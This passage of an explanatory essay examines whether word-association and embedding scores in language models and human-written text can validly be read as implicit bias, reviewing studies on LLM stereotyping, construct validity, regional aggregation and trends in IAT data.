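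These correlations suggest that both tests largely measure the same associations in a model. But the correlations are imprecise because they rest on only 21 points, from seven models tested in three conditions each (with no instruction about identity, as a Straattaal speaker, and as a non-speaker). With so few points, the correlation of 0.58 would have a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.8. Some of the agreement may also come from how much each model knows about Straattaal, or from the instruction to answer as a speaker, which could shift both scores.

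The topic also matters, because Straattaal developed among people from migrant families. A model can say this without expressing prejudice, and developers have little reason to train it not to. When asked how positive or negative each variety is, people rated Straattaal 44 points worse than standard Dutch, while GPT-5.1 rated it 10 points worse and Claude rated it 6 points worse. A study that compared pairings with ratings on a more sensitive question might find a weaker correlation.

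Oldenhof and colleagues also gave the pairing test to 40 people, with no time pressure. Their mean score was 0.84, and in 100 of the 160 completed tests, they assigned every Straattaal word to the migrant name and every standard Dutch word to the other name. The researchers concluded that people had probably noticed the two categories and sorted the words deliberately. For people, the test seems to be mainly an indirect self-report.

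*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025), a study of altruism, raises a similar doubt. Its adapted IAT asks a model to sort words like "generous" and "greedy" under "other-interest" or "self-interest". All 24 models favoured the altruistic pairing, averaging 0.87 on the same scale from −1 to 1. But "selfish" belongs under "self-interest" by definition, so knowing what the words mean is enough to score well. Andric says readers should interpret the scores as explicit semantic associations, not unconscious attitudes.

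Scores on the adapted IAT correlated at 0.34 with how altruistic the models said they were, and at 0.22 with how often they recommended the generous option in 17 scenarios. Neither correlation was statistically significant. With only 24 models, 42 percent of which scored above 0.9 on the sorting task, the study couldn't have reliably detected a moderate relationship. The results don't support the idea that the adapted IAT predicts how a model will behave, but they also don't show that the measures are unrelated.

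The Dutch study appeared in November 2026, but GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet date from 2025. Their makers have since released newer models, so these figures don't describe the strongest models of late 2026.

### Two biases or two tasks

*A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) defends the pairing tests because they closely resemble how psychologists measure implicit bias in people. The tests share the IAT's word lists and its logic of comparing associations. But the IAT relies on response times, whereas a model states which words go together. If a person did that, a researcher would probably count it as a self-report.

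*Could you be wrong* (2025) notes that researchers call these biases implicit partly because the prompt asks only for the pairs, so the model doesn't explain its answers. But many explicit tests don't ask for explanations either. In the Dutch study, for example, the models gave only numerical ratings.

It is also hard to call the pairings unconscious. Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to moderate its own responses, and it flagged very few, which they interpret as a lack of attention to subtle bias. However, a list that pairs "salary" with "Ben" does not fit moderation categories such as harassment, hate and self-harm, which were the kind GPT-4 was given.

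In the 2024 draft of *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai and colleagues called their score "LLM Implicit Bias". In the published 2025 version, they renamed it word association bias, warned against comparing it directly with the Implicit Association Test (IAT), and said that measuring something indirectly doesn't show whether it is conscious. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) uses associations to diagnose errors in content moderation, without assuming that a model has anything like a human subconscious.

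The remaining sense of "implicit" is "indirect", but it is unclear what the test measures indirectly. When a woman reports no racial preference, psychologists can ask whether she is hiding an attitude or is wrong about it, because they assume she has one apart from her answer. Nobody has shown that a model's rating is likewise a report of a separate attitude. The same network produces both the rating and the pairs, and Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that the prompts may just draw out the same learned associations in different ways.

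Two prompts can also produce different results because they contain different questions. A model can reject the claim that women are bad at managing people and still choose Ben over Julia to lead a management workshop, without contradicting itself. The first question is about women's ability, while the second requires a choice between two people identified by little more than their names. GPT-4 made fewer biased decisions when Bai and colleagues asked it about one person at a time. It approved of female students studying science 91 percent of the time and humanities 100 percent of the time.

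Forced choices can also turn a small preference into a large score. Suppose a model is 51 percent likely to pair each office word with Ben and 51 percent likely to pair each home word with Julia. If it is set to always give the likelier answer, it will score 1, the same as a model that is 99 percent likely to make each pairing. A rating scale would probably put the first model close to neutral.

The better comparisons keep the task the same and change one thing. In the Dutch study, naming the ethnic groups in the pairing prompt made the models' answers more stereotypical. If the models had been hiding associations whenever the topic was obvious, naming the groups should have made their answers less stereotypical, though they had little reason to hide associations on this topic. Apsel and Jones also kept the task the same and found that Claude's stereotypes mostly shrank when it could reason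 first. So the format of the questions doesn't fully explain the results, and how far a model applies its alignment training seems to matter too.

A single set of associations could produce both results if training affected some answers more than others, so the results don't require two separate biases. The gap still matters in practice, because a company that tested its model only with direct questions would miss stereotypes that affect what the model writes. Researchers could find out how much of the gap comes from the tasks themselves by offering "neither" as an answer in the pairing test, or by removing "neutral" from the rating scale.

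## The evidence needed before a text score is read as implicit bias

A high text score can come from implicit bias, openly expressed opinions or the rarity of certain names. A researcher who interprets the score as implicit bias therefore needs results that the other explanations would not predict.

Li and colleagues, whose argument implies that text alone can't separate the two kinds of bias, propose a three-phase procedure for gathering such evidence, called the Construct Validity Protocol. Researchers first define what they want to measure and list what they might confuse it with. They then design the score to reduce the effect of those other influences, for example by giving all the texts a similar length and style. Finally, they report the evidence on five "validity cards", which cover repeatability, agreement with an independent measure, independence from confounding influences, differences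 in score between texts known to differ, and prediction of outcomes.

Such evidence is rare. Li and colleagues graded 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that introduced computational measures of social concepts. Eleven contained rigorous evidence that the measure was repeatable, but only one had equally rigorous evidence that it agreed with an independent measure, and none fully ruled out influences like topic and style. The grades are coarse (yes, partial or no), and the protocol is still largely untried. Li and colleagues ran two of its five cards, on a measure of gratitude in online comments.

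### A stated construct

Feest (2020) argues in *Construct validity in psychological tests* that a test is valid only as a measure of a particular construct, and that its validity comes in degrees. A test may capture only some features of a construct, or it may capture a broad construct that lumps several things together. Feest finds no agreed concept of an implicit attitude.

A researcher has to choose one sense of "implicit" to know which results would count against reading a text score as implicit bias. If "implicit" means that writers are unaware of an association, evidence that they can accurately predict what the program will find in their own text would count against that reading. If it means "automatic", the association should be weaker in text that writers had time and reason to revise than in their quick replies. If it means only "indirect", every text score qualifies and no result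 could count against the reading, so calling a score implicit adds no information about the writers.

Under the protocol, researchers also collect examples that experts agree are high, low or borderline on the construct. This is easy for gratitude ("Thanks!!" is high) but hard for implicit bias. Although experts can recognise a slur, they can't tell that a text's writer has strong implicit and weak explicit bias unless the writer has taken tests of both.

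### Repeatability

A score should not depend much on which reasonable list of pleasant words a researcher picks, or on the random numbers that start the training. An ordinary correlation is a poor check of this. Suppose one version of a score gives three topics 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The correlation is 1, although every topic's score differs by 0.3. Li and colleagues recommend the intraclass correlation instead, which falls when one version's scores are all higher or lower than the other's. In this example it is 0.47. By a common rule of thumb, 0.75 is good and 0.90 is excellent.

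Eight versions of the gratitude measure varied in language model, method of combining word vectors, punctuation, and capitalization. Across 2,000 comments, the intraclass correlation was 0.85 for a single version and 0.98 for the average of all eight.

If two equally suitable lists of names gave race bias scores with opposite signs, neither score could support a claim about implicit bias. But agreement between the lists proves little, since a score that only reflects how rare a group's names are could be perfectly repeatable.

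### Agreement with response times and self-reports

Suppose researchers have six measures for each of 100 topics: two text scores from different corpora and word lists, mean scores on two response-time tests, and mean answers to two survey questions. The table gives invented correlations for three possible outcomes:

| Measures compared | Supports implicit reading | Blend | Text scores agree only with each other |
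|---|---|---|---|
| The two text scores | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The two response-time tests | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The two self-reports | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Response time and self-report | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Text and response time | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Text and self-report | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Even in the first outcome, the text scores correlate with self-reports at 0.25. This is no objection to the implicit reading, because implicit bias is itself related to what people report. If the text scores were related to self-reports only through whatever the response-time tests measure, the expected correlation would be:

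$$r_{\text{text, self}} = \frac{r_{\text{text, time}} \times r_{\text{time, self}}}{r_{\text{time, time}}} = \frac{0.50 \times 0.35}{0.70} = 0.25$$

Dividing by the correlation between the two response-time tests corrects for their random error. In the blend, the same formula gives 0.45 × 0.35 / 0.70, or about 0.23, but the actual correlation between text scores and self-reports is 0.45. The text scores must therefore share something with self-reports that the response-time tests don't measure, which counts against reading the text scores as implicit bias alone. The shared factor could be openly stated opinion, or a cultural influence on both text and survey answers.

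The last outcome, in which the text scores are consistent but unrelated to anybody's measured attitudes, would be the clearest failure of convergent validity. The scores might be consistent because they reflect the same facts about the world, or the same difference in how common the names are.

The first outcome is less favourable than it looks, because about half of what the two text scores share is something other than what the response-time tests measure. If the scores shared only what those tests measure, they would correlate at about 0.36 (0.50² / 0.70), but they correlate at 0.70.

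The number of topics also matters. If text scores were equally related to both kinds of measure, a gap as wide as the one between 0.50 and 0.25 would arise by chance in fewer than one in 50 samples of 100 topics, but in about one in five samples of 30 topics.

To test incremental validity, researchers predict mean response-time scores from self-reports and nuisance variables such as name frequency, then check whether adding the text score improves the prediction. If it doesn't, the text score adds no evidence of implicit bias beyond those predictors. Bhatia and Walasek's model improved the prediction beyond stated preferences, which is one part of this test. The Twitter scores of van Loon and colleagues were no longer significantly related to the IAT after a control for name frequency.

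A failure can be misleading, though, as the gratitude example shows. Li and colleagues found that features representing a comment's topic explained 78 percent of the variation in the gratitude score, which they treat as a warning sign. But those features came from the words in the comments, presumably including "thanks", so they partly measured gratitude too. Adding the score still improved the identification of thankful comments from 0.966 to 0.983, where 1 is perfect. Similarly, controlling for self-reports removes any implicit bias that people know about and honestly report, so a text score that fails this strict test might still reflect implicit bias, although passing it is good support for the score.

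### Behaviour and experiments

If a text score reflects implicit bias, it should help predict behaviour that people don't deliberate about, such as how close they sit to someone. A score that predicted only carefully considered public statements would look more like a measure of explicit bias.

The expected effect is small because response-time tests add little to what self-reports predict. A text score that predicted behaviour much better than the IAT would be useful, but it would probably be measuring something besides implicit bias.

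Li and colleagues also recommend including an outcome that the construct should not predict. If a region's racial bias score predicted its rainfall as well as it predicted its hiring decisions, the score would probably reflect geography.

Experiments could separate explicit from implicit bias more directly. Researchers might ask 1,000 people to write about the same news stories and tell a random half that their names will appear with the text. Being named should affect what people are willing to state more than what they automatically associate. If the named half's text showed much weaker bias, that would count against reading the score as implicit bias.

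In a second experiment, the researchers could repeatedly pair an invented group with pleasant words, check that IAT scores changed while self-reports did not, and then collect writing about the group. If the text score measures implicit bias, it should change too. A lack of change would be harder to interpret, because earlier experiments often changed IAT scores without a corresponding change in behaviour.

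Both experiments need only one text score for each half. The researchers can repeatedly shuffle the writers between halves and retrain the vectors to see how large a difference arises by chance.

Li and colleagues propose another approach, "counterfactual neutralization", in which a language model rewrites each text to remove the construct being measured but keep the topic. The measure is the original score minus the new one. To remove implicit bias, the model would have to recognise associations that nobody stated, which is the problem researchers are trying to solve. Removing open opinions is more realistic. If that lowered the score from 0.6 to 0.1, open opinions probably produced most of the original score. If the score stayed near 0.6, they probably didn't, but accurate reporting or name frequency could have produced it instead of implicit bias.

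### Topics, regions and authors

A correlation across topics or regions doesn't show that the same relationship holds across people. *Establishing Construct Validity Evidence for Regional Measures* (Hehman, Calanchini and colleagues, 2019) gives an invented example in which richer states have more car accidents, although within each state, richer people have fewer. Researchers who infer one relationship from the other commit the ecological fallacy.

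The correlation between implicit and explicit racial bias can vary greatly with the level of aggregation. Hehman and colleagues analysed data from about 1.5 million White and 270,000 Black Americans who visited Project Implicit between 2002 and 2015. Among White respondents, the correlation was 0.22 across individuals, 0.27 across counties, 0.77 across metropolitan areas and 0.85 across states. Among Black respondents, it was 0.24 across metropolitan areas and 0.80 across states.

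Part of the increase comes from averaging, which cancels random error. Hehman and colleagues doubt that averaging explains the whole increase, because the correlations for Black respondents were similar at the county and state levels despite the much smaller sample. They interpret regional averages of the two measures as reflecting one underlying racial bias.

That makes regional comparisons a poor way to test whether text reflects implicit bias. Suppose a text score correlates at 0.60 with implicit bias across states. Even if the score reflected only implicit bias, its expected correlation with explicit bias would be about 0.60 × 0.85, or 0.51. With 50 states and Washington, DC, researchers couldn't reliably distinguish those two correlations.

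Smaller regions have the opposite problem, because their averages are too noisy. From one year to the next, White respondents' mean implicit bias correlated at 0.69 across states but 0.03 across counties. If the true differences between counties were stable, even a perfect text score could correlate at no more than about 0.16 with one year of county averages (the square root of the unrounded county correlation, 0.025).

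Researchers who want to make claims about writers have to know who wrote what. Bryson (2017), one of the WEAT's inventors, gives an example in the blog post *We didn't prove prejudice is true*. On the IAT, Korean Americans and Japanese Americans each associated the other group's names more easily with unpleasant words. Bryson and her colleagues couldn't check for the same pattern in text because they didn't know which parts of the web each group had written.

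*POLAR* (Bento, Buzelin and colleagues, 2026) gives every author a separate score. It adds an artificial word for each author to the vocabulary of BERT, a language model. It then puts this word at the start of all the author's posts and trains the model a little further, so that the word's vector comes to summarise how the author writes. The score is the difference between the vector's mean cosine similarities to two lists of words, as in the WEAT for each target word, divided by the standard deviation of the cosines.

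Scoring each author separately reveals differences that a pooled score hides. A corpus may link immigrants with crime because all its authors link them slightly, or because a few link them constantly. The vectors do carry information about authors. On Twitter, a single score contrasting words about scams and finance with words about daily life ranked a random bot above a random human about 96 percent of the time.

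Bento and colleagues also scored 2,082 users of Stormfront, a white-supremacist forum. Every user was significantly closer to racial slurs than to neutral words, with a mean score of 1.33. Such a uniform result is suspicious with only about five sentences per user. The users were also, on average, closer to positive words than to negative ones, and none was significantly closer to violent words than to peaceful ones. The slur scores may be high because slurs and the artificial author words are both rare, and rare words tend to have similar vectors. Scoring members of an ordinary forum the same way would show how much of the 1.33 is specific to Stormfront.

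Even if the scores are accurate, they don't separate explicit from implicit bias. Bento and colleagues had no IAT scores or survey answers from the users. Also, someone who posts slurs on a white-supremacist forum is expressing an opinion openly.

Researchers would need posts, survey answers and IAT scores from the same people to make the missing comparison. They would need about 350 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15 between text scores and IAT scores after controlling for self-reports. Giving each person several IATs would reduce the noise. If a text score predicted people's survey answers but did not help predict their IAT scores once those answers were taken into account, that would be evidence against reading the score as implicit bias, regardless of the results across topics.

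### What readers notice

Another way to check a text score is to test whether readers notice the same association. Müller, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2025) tested this with German news in *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?*, an experiment published in *Computational Communication Research*. The original corpus had 697,913 articles, too many for anyone to read, so they built small sets of sentences that linked Italians with either fear or admiration.

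The links were indirect. One sentence might mention an Italian actor's private life, and another might call an actor's performance admirable. Both contained the word "actor", but neither described Italians as admirable. A control set had no such links to either emotion.

The researchers first checked that these sentences affected the embedding score. They removed every mention of Italians from the corpus, inserted one set of 347 sentence pairs, and trained GloVe on the result. Because vectors trained on so few mentions are unstable, they repeated the training 100 times for each set. The median score leaned towards admiration for the admiration set and towards fear for the fear set. The control set's median was in between, closer to admiration.

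Then 1,937 people each read 50 sentences from one of the sets and rated their portrayal of Italians. The set they read explained 20 percent of the variation in how positive they found the portrayal, 21 percent for perceived admiration and 16 percent for perceived fear, which are large effects. The ratings mostly differed in the same direction as the embedding scores, but readers didn't rate the admiration set as less fearful than the control set.

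Müller and colleagues interpret this as evidence of semantic validity, meaning a score matches how readers understand a text. They distinguish it from statistical validity, which includes repeatability, and from predictive validity, which is agreement with outside data such as IAT scores. The result is good support for using embeddings to describe how news portrays a group.

In this study, "implicit" describes how a text conveys an association, not whether its writers are aware of the association or can control it. The researchers couldn't find enough sentences that linked Italians with fear, so they took sentences about Spaniards and changed the nationality. Readers still noticed the fear, but no journalist had written those sentences about Italians, so the result isn't evidence about the journalists' implicit bias. Readers also answered direct questions, so they could report whatever they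 noticed.

It is also uncertain whether readers noticed the indirect links. One published example connects an Italian politician with an "escalation", which sounds bad even without a second sentence about people fearing an escalation. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one group, which they chose because the original coverage was balanced. With three sets of sentences, they also couldn't show that text with twice the score conveys an association twice as strong.

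### Which changes first

Greenwald suggested that timing could help explain why text scores and IAT scores match. If text scores change first, language may be shaping people's associations. If IAT scores change first, people's associations may be shaping what they write. If both change together, a third factor may be driving them.

A standard way to test this is Granger causality, which asks whether the past of one series improves predictions of another. With monthly data, researchers could fit:

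$$\text{IAT}_t = \alpha + \beta\,\text{IAT}_{t-1} + \gamma\,\text{text}_{t-1} + \text{error}$$

If γ is clearly different from zero, last month's text score helps predict this month's mean IAT score, even after controlling for last month's IAT score. The researchers then swap the two series to test whether last month's IAT score helps predict this month's text score.

Despite the name, this doesn't establish causation. A news event could change what people write within a day and their associations over several months, so the text would change before IAT scores did without influencing them.

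The test works best when attitudes change direction, because two series that both fall steadily will look related whatever the cause. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V* (Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji, 2026) reports such a change in data from Project Implicit. Most biases had fallen or held steady from 2007 to 2020, but among 2.5 million Americans tested from 2021 to 2024, bias rose on all seven topics, on both implicit and explicit measures.

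Implicit bias about race, skin tone, disability and body weight seems to have changed direction before explicit bias did. IAT scores reversed between April and August 2020, and self-reports reversed between April and December 2021. A text score for these topics that changed direction in mid-2020 would match the IAT, while one that changed in 2021 would match self-reports and be evidence against reading it as implicit bias. Attitudes to gay people can't be used for this test because both measures changed direction within a month of each other. Charlesworth and colleagues describe the search for turning points as exploratory, so the one-year gap needs confirmation.

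The reversals are also tiny. For race, the rise was about 0.03 standard deviations on both the IAT and self-reports. That was a 6 percent rise on the IAT and a 79 percent rise in self-reports, which started close to zero. A monthly text score would have to be extremely stable to detect a change that small. Events in 2020 could also mislead researchers. After a police officer murdered George Floyd in May, many more texts mentioned Black Americans alongside words about killing and protest, which could have changed a text score for race even if no writer's attitudes changed. Disability and body weight may be safer topics, although news about the pandemic often mentioned both.

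The longer trend offers a better test, because on some topics the two measures moved apart. The table gives the start and end of each trend. IAT results are D scores, self-reports use a scale from −3 to 3, and positive numbers favour the dominant group:

| Topic | IAT, 2007 | IAT, 2024 | Self-report, 2007 | Self-report, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Race | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
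| Age | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Disability | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Body weight | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.65 |

Self-reported bias and IAT scores both fell for race and sexuality, so a falling text score on those topics would fit either measure. For age, disability and body weight, self-reported bias fell by at least a third while IAT scores stayed level or rose. If text scores for these three topics also fell by about a third, they would match self-reported bias. If they stayed level, that would support the implicit reading, though unchanged culture or facts could also explain it. Body weight needs extra caution because its IAT switched from pictures of faces to silhouettes in 2010.

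Researchers who know their writers' politics could make the test more precise. From 2021 to 2024, liberals' self-reports became more favourable to gay people (from −0.38 to −0.45), while their mean IAT score stayed at −0.04. The bias score of text by liberals should therefore have changed over those years only if it follows explicit attitudes.

Charlesworth and colleagues compared attitudes with Google searches about "sexual grooming", a theme of anti-gay rhetoric. In months when searches rose, self-reported anti-gay bias tended to rise too (r = 0.33), though neither series consistently led the other. IAT scores showed no such relationship with searches. Searches aren't the same as published writing, but in this case what people typed tracked explicit attitudes more closely than implicit ones.

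New laws could provide further turning points. Charlesworth and colleagues cite evidence that attitudes changed course quickly when states and then the federal government legalised same-sex marriage. Because states acted at different times, researchers could compare text from each state before and after its law changed. This would show whether text responds to a new norm, but probably not which kind of bias it reflects, because explicit and implicit bias agree so closely across states.

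### Wording that fits the evidence

The table matches evidence about the invented Marovians with the most that a researcher could reasonably claim. Every row assumes the evidence in the first one:

| Evidence | Wording it permits |
|---|---|
| The score holds across word lists and training runs, and after controls for word frequency | "An association between Marovians and unpleasant words in this corpus" |
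| Readers of samples from the corpus notice the same association | "A negative portrayal of Marovians in this corpus" |
| Across many topics, text scores agree with average survey answers or IAT scores | "An association that probably reflects attitudes or culture in this population" |
| The agreement with average IAT scores remains after controls for self-reports and nuisances | "A correlate of average implicit bias across these topics" |
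| Individual writers' text scores predict their own IAT scores beyond their self-reports | "An indicator of implicit bias among these writers" |
| In experiments, the score also changes with writers' associations but not with pressure to hide their opinions | "The implicit bias of these writers" |

"Implicit" in the last three rows means automatic. To claim that the writers are unaware of their bias, a researcher would also have to ask them to predict their own scores and find that they couldn't.
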